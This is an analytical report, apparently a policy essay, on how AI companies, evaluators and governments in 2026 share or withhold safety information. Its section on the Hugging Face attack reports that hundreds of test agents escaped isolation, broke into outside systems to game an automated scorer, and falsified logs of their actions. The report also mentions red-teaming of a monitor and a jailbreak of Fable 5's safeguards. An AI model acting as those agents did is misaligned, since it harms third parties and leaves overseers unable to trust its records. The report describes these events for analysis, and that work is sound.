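The leading American developers publish some safety information and exchange some in private, but they now show more to outside evaluators than to each other. Rivals learn only what the company lets the evaluator publish. This can work well for information about how a model misbehaved, but much less well when the evidence of danger would also help a competitor build better models.

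| Channel | What passes through it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and system cards | Safety methods, test results, some incident reports | Anyone |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests | Results from testing each other's released models | The two companies, then anyone |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, internal data, interviews with staff | The evaluator; the public sees what remains after redaction |

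### What companies tell each other

Of these channels, only publication reaches every rival, including those in China, but the developer decides what to publish and when. A system card usually comes out with the model or later, and the company may have been using the model internally for months by then. A rival building a similar model may run into the same dangers the developer found before it can read about them.

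The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is meant to be faster and more private. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong to it. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had voluntarily agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people who want to misuse them, and capabilities that could be dangerous. It also runs a fund for independent safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how often members exchange warnings.

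In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August, including some that were unflattering to their own models. They switched off some of the safeguards around the models for these tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer but made more things up.

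However, the exercise covered only models that were already on sale, so neither company could warn the other about a problem before release. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared competition regulators. A wish to keep their plans secret would explain this equally well, since a company that tests its rival's next model learns how capable it is and roughly when it will be released.

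### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator avoids part of this problem because it doesn't sell a competing model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An evaluator can examine that material and publish its conclusions.

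In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

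METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR can too, but Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then describe what kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

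Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there by invitation, while a bank can't send its inspectors away. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models.

It is too early to judge the new arrangement. By 5 November METR had published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It had also published an assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating, but had begun that work well before the embedded team arrived. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had carried out a similar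 exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

An evaluator that has worked inside several companies can spot problems they share. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of cases across the major companies in which agents had acted against their developers' or users' intentions. No company could have compiled that list alone, because none would let a competitor read its transcripts.

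The drawback is that METR, a small organisation, now holds many companies' secrets. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Copies of the models worked as agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet and usually from one another. The agents got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

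The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 8–13 July | Agents under test coordinate with one another and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
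| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August | OpenAI describes earlier incidents in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

Rivalry doesn't seem to have caused the early delay. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, so the warning from May had not reached them. Even with an agreement to share information, a company can't warn others about a danger it hasn't recognised. Once OpenAI made the connection, it went public within about a day. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so we can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have disclosed an incident as quickly if nobody outside the company could see it.

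METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

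METR also found that many of the agents had unsolvable tasks and wanted to fool the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. This matters to every developer that relies on such records to check what its agents have done.

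OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. METR wasn't asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

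Within those limits, OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six. They started with about 285 transcripts and finished with about 1,300, after pointing out gaps in the first set. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted in the report.

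METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. A company that wants to hide a worse incident might never invite an evaluator.

Other developers could learn a good deal from what OpenAI published. OpenAI had been monitoring many models' chains of thought, but not in these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from that unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. A competitor could use these findings to extend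 monitoring to its own tests and check them for impossible tasks, without learning anything about how to train a stronger model.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Safety information is harder to separate from information about capabilities when the danger is the speed of progress. If AI helps a company build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them, so outsiders have good reason to want to know how fast this is happening. But the evidence is in the company's research results, which are what its competitors most want to see.

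For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing around 15 of its staff. It saw test scores for unreleased models, how much computing power the company used for different kinds of training, and measurements of how efficient its algorithms had become. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

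METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

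METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

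That analysis was sensitive because its evidence could help Anthropic's competitors. Suppose METR wanted to show that a shortage of training data won't slow Anthropic down. The most convincing evidence would be a description of how Anthropic gets by with less data, and any competitor with the same shortage could then try the same method. Stating only that there is no bottleneck reveals much less, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

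In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic made them for safety and how much for its own benefit. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

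METR's other work suggests that a report's subject made the difference. METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with whether models might act against their developer. In its early 2026 study of four companies and its report on Hugging Face, it said the companies had removed nothing important beyond what it noted in the text. All three dealt mainly with how models behave, not with how a company improves them.

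This is one of the clearest cases of competition reducing the safety information that the public receives, because Anthropic named other developers as the reason, though it did not say whether it meant American or Chinese ones. But METR made public some information that would otherwise have stayed private. It compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

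In this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Its terms for METR's embedded team give it a narrower right to redact, but they still protect certain details of model architecture, and Anthropic still regards information about training and computing power as too sensitive to publish. We will learn more when the team reports on a subject that Anthropic's competitors care about.

### Delay and legal liability

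Information that a company is willing to share may still arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident more than five weeks after first disclosing its involvement. Much of that time went into the investigation, and OpenAI was still revising its understanding while METR was there. But the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and other companies' agents have done similar things. With a short early warning, rivals could have looked for the behaviour before anyone understood its cause. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers would be a much longer delay if the company applied it to a safety finding.

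Legal liability gives companies another reason to say little. In its report, OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. That admission is useful to other developers, but a lawyer suing OpenAI could also quote it. A company's lawyers may prefer a vaguer account, or may keep the investigation under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows redactions for this reason. But a company that hides a known danger may face a worse lawsuit later.

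METR has called on developers to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. If they all did, a company that admitted to an incident would look less unusual and might have less to lose.

### Antitrust law and the danger of a cartel

American antitrust law, which protects competition, could also discourage companies from working together on safety. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it, an approach called the rule of reason.

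Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks many safety collaborations would pass that test, but that companies may avoid them because of the uncertainty. In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission instead withdrew their existing guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

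An agreement to pause development is the hardest case. If several developers agreed to tell each other when a model fails a safety test, and to stop developing similar models until they had a solution, a court could treat this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it could cause legal trouble, because the other project would have to accept the help, and that could count as an agreement between competitors.

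Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research. That law guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. An amendment could allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they were transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about frontier AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
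- The two agencies could issue new guidelines with explicit protection for safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before carrying it out.

The objection is that competitors could use safety as cover for a cartel. If the three leading developers agreed not to release stronger models for six months, each could save money on training and keep charging for its existing models without fear of losing customers to a better one. They might also agree on safety standards so expensive that smaller companies couldn't meet them. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a pause was meant to improve safety or protect profits, and executives might have both motives. Felstead accepts that AI companies should remain subject to antitrust law and that parts of the industry are already highly concentrated.

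Antitrust law is a strong objection to unsupervised pauses but a weak one to sharing incident reports, because a company can learn from a rival's accident without producing less or charging more. Sharing test results for unreleased models falls in between, because the results reveal how strong a competitor's next product is, and companies could use that to coordinate their releases. Sending the results through an evaluator that passed on only the safety findings would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, since courts can also find an illegal agreement when competitors coordinate through a go-between.

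It isn't clear how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. The Forum's agreement and the joint tests both went ahead without a special exemption. Trade secrecy would still limit what companies share even if Congress adopted all of Felstead's proposals. Anthropic removed the evidence from METR's November report to keep it from competitors, and an antitrust exemption would not have changed that.

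## How have governments changed what developers may release or must disclose?

Rivalry between countries gives a government two reasons to interfere in how companies release AI. It wants to keep the strongest models away from rivals, which favours secrecy and control. It also wants to know what those models can do, so it asks developers for information they don't publish. In 2026 the American government acted on both. It arranged early access to frontier models, forced two of them off the market for 19 days and kept its testing rules secret. California and the European Union require developers to publish some safety information, although the most sensitive material goes only to officials.

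### The institutes drop the word "safety"

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech. America's, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules it considered needlessly burdensome to American companies.

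The institutes' testing has changed less than their names. Both still examine American models before release under voluntary agreements, and they tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI has also become a public source of information on China's progress. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Americans can learn from such reports how close their rivals are, and in some models of AI races that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

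### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its unusual hacking abilities. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

- They had to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
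- They had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would share information about software flaws found with AI and coordinate repairs. It explicitly ruled out requiring a licence to release models.

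PPC Land compares the framework to an earlier mandatory reporting requirement, introduced under President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Supporters of the new order argue, for example in the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, that it standardises companies' existing practice of giving trusted defenders early access, and that it helps the government learn about dangerous abilities in time to protect the country. This is reasonable, since a hospital or power company can't prepare for a kind of attack it doesn't know is possible.

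Rivalry between countries was an explicit motive for the order. Its aims include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and it promises a cybersecurity effort that strengthens "our global AI dominance".

### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone.

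According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government never published the order as a rule. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the order look unnecessary.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models but also develops its own, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If this is right, the export controls did not keep that particular ability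 from foreigners, who could download Kimi K2.7 for free.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman as saying officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

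This is one of the clearest cases of a government restricting a release along national lines. The immediate concern was misuse, but that alone would not explain why the order applied to a French customer and not to an American one. However, the order restricted access to a closed model, whose weights Anthropic had never planned to publish.

The dispute also led to more sharing of safety information. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models and their safeguards, tell it about serious jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them and set aside computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. If officials and companies had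 already agreed on such a scale, they might have settled the dispute without withdrawing Fable 5.

A report about one jailbreak took a product off the market for 19 days. Having seen this, some developers may become more careful about what they put in writing, which could be a drawback.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

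Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare. Conner sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner's employer and a think tank critical of Trump. No single measure amounts to a licence, but OpenAI had just watched the government withdraw the models of a competitor, Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Conner objects that one president can decide this in secret, with no law that sets a standard or lets a company appeal. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of its models, which made the decision harder to trust.

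Although Anthropic had just lost its main product, its position was fairly close to Conner's. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had written into law.

Forced withdrawals could also push foreign customers towards Chinese developers, even though the controls are meant to preserve an American lead. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, the National Law Review reports. A foreign business that worries about this can download a Chinese model instead. Nobody has measured how many customers switched because of the June orders.

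### A framework that few people may read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. On 4 August officials went through it with a group of large companies but did not let them photograph the document, so the companies must rely partly on memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on these meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with logs of who used them.

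Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This reduces the burden on developers, but the government may learn little about the months when a company uses a new model internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing before release. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for telling the public about such incidents.

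Open models, including Chinese ones, are exempt from Trump's AI framework, which leaves a large gap. But Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought the exemption could still give Chinese companies a boost. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

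Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

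Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing a hacking test would show attackers what to try and let a developer train its model to do badly on it. But the government can keep a test secret and still say which models must be tested. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules did this for decades. The rules stated the encryption key length or chip performance at which controls began, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could then work out its obligations without seeing anything sensitive.

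The secrecy also affects competition between developers. Only the companies in the process know the terms, and critics cited by Nolan (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A smaller developer nearing the frontier wouldn't know when to expect a 30-day delay or how to become a trusted partner.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies to start using "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" on the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document, which commits companies to four layers of controls and audits:

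1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

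The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could spread safety methods, and they include xAI, which doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They still carry some antitrust risk because the accord doesn't change the law, but the companies may reasonably expect an administration that signed it not to sue them for attending.

The accord contains no penalties and no duty to report to the public. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so each company can choose an evaluator and decide what counts as passing. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the company could comply without sharing them with the public, the government or competitors.

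The agreement may still increase safety investment. A company that had no internal audit team has now promised to create one, and xAI, which has shown little sign of a safety team, has the most to add. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The safety duties in these rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. On the EU's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026,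 though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the public | Nothing | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Summary of training data |
| To officials | Nothing | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents; technical documents on request |
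| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Both also protect whistleblowers, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

These laws reduce the competitive pressure to withhold information. If every large developer must publish a report when it releases a model, a company that does so discloses only the kinds of information its competitors must also disclose. The laws also make late reports, like those on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, less likely.

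These laws still have large gaps. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and keeps incident reports out of public records, although the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. It mostly counts an event as a serious incident only if someone is hurt or the event reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That may be why Axios reported in September that state laws don't capture what happened at Hugging Face. A fine of $1 million also means little to a company that spends billions on a model. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but its rules send most safety information to regulators rather than the public.

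The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive order, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named California's among the likely targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write California's SB 53 and similar laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That would preserve the current level of disclosure and spare companies from following different rules in each state, but states could no longer raise the standard if Congress failed to.

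### Who knows more than before?

The American government can now see some closed models weeks before their release, and California and the EU receive incident reports that companies could previously keep private. The day before Trump signed the June order, the European Commission also confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos.

There is less evidence that the public has lost information as a result. Companies still publish system cards, SB 53 now requires some of that reporting, and Anthropic promised to show its threat reports to officials before publishing them. But new information has mostly not been shared with the public. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies and governments were testing or using models with harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

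Developers outside the process have lost more, because they have to compete under rules they can't read. Allied governments could also lose if the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question. Britain's institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework rules out such sharing, rivalry with China will have reduced the exchange of safety information between allies.

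## Can the United States and China share safety information while they compete?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have said little about how it will work. If American secrecy can stop companies from sharing safety information with allied governments, sharing it with China should be harder still. The risk depends largely on what the two governments send through the channel. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build agents from a warning that some had escaped from a test, but some testing methods would immediately make its models more dangerous.

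### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took longer to start talks. China confirmed plans for a formal dialogue in May 2026, when both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

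Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials had met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House's list of results, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains two on AI:

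- a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

China announced the same two things in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The article used "artificial intelligence" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead.

Trump ruled out sharing American technology. The day after the summit, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Xi had said at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry later called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to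 Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

These positions are roughly what one would expect from a leader and a follower. China would gain more than the United States from cooperation that exposed each side's methods to the other, so Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence that Beijing puts safety above competition. Trump's refusal rules out deals like the one Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the leader shares discoveries in exchange for the follower's restraint, but it doesn't rule out warnings about accidents.

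Specialists disagree about how the American lead affects the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes Trump's confidence in the lead made him more willing to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks the lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries can manage, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

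### Which incidents, which agencies and how fast?

The agreement doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The specialists VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a similar company in China, that would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

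It is also unclear who would operate each end of the channel. Triolo said it would probably need technical staff, who could work at existing safety institutions. In the United States, CAISI is an obvious candidate, although the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has led much of the preparation. China's association of safety institutes is a less obvious candidate because it did not appear to be set up for testing. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that both presidents should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems, which would require a way for the technical staff to alert them.

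How quickly one country can warn the other depends on companies as well as governments. Triolo said both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. American federal law has no general requirement of this kind, and California usually gives companies 15 days to report.

Even if a company reports an incident as soon as it discovers its role, the report can come late. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, it could have spent that week investigating an unexplained attack from American computers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate.

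Both governments also have reasons to withhold safety information. In June, a report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards led Washington to restrict an American company's product. Chinese officials might expect a harsher response if they reported an accident at a Chinese developer, since American officials have already threatened sanctions over distillation. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

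### What the Shenzhen meeting added

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Commerce Department then issued its rule on rented computing power, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

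The AI talks produced few results. Thorbecke points out that China's official account had one line on them, according to which the two countries were to improve communication, prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had still changed since September, when he likened fears about AI to a hoax. He now said that super intelligence might be "too super".

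Bessent added that the presidents had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, which is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, says the Chinese account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that American officials haven't explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. A limit on how armies use AI also isn't an exchange of safety information, and none of these statements defined an incident or named the people who would handle one.

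The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026).

### What can rivals share safely?

The most detailed treatment of this question comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four ways in which joint safety work could hurt a country:

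1. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of safety work. The table gives the main concerns for each.

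| Area | What the rivals would share | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's equipment and security; a backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | Definitions, reporting rules and safety procedures | One side shapes the rules to suit itself |
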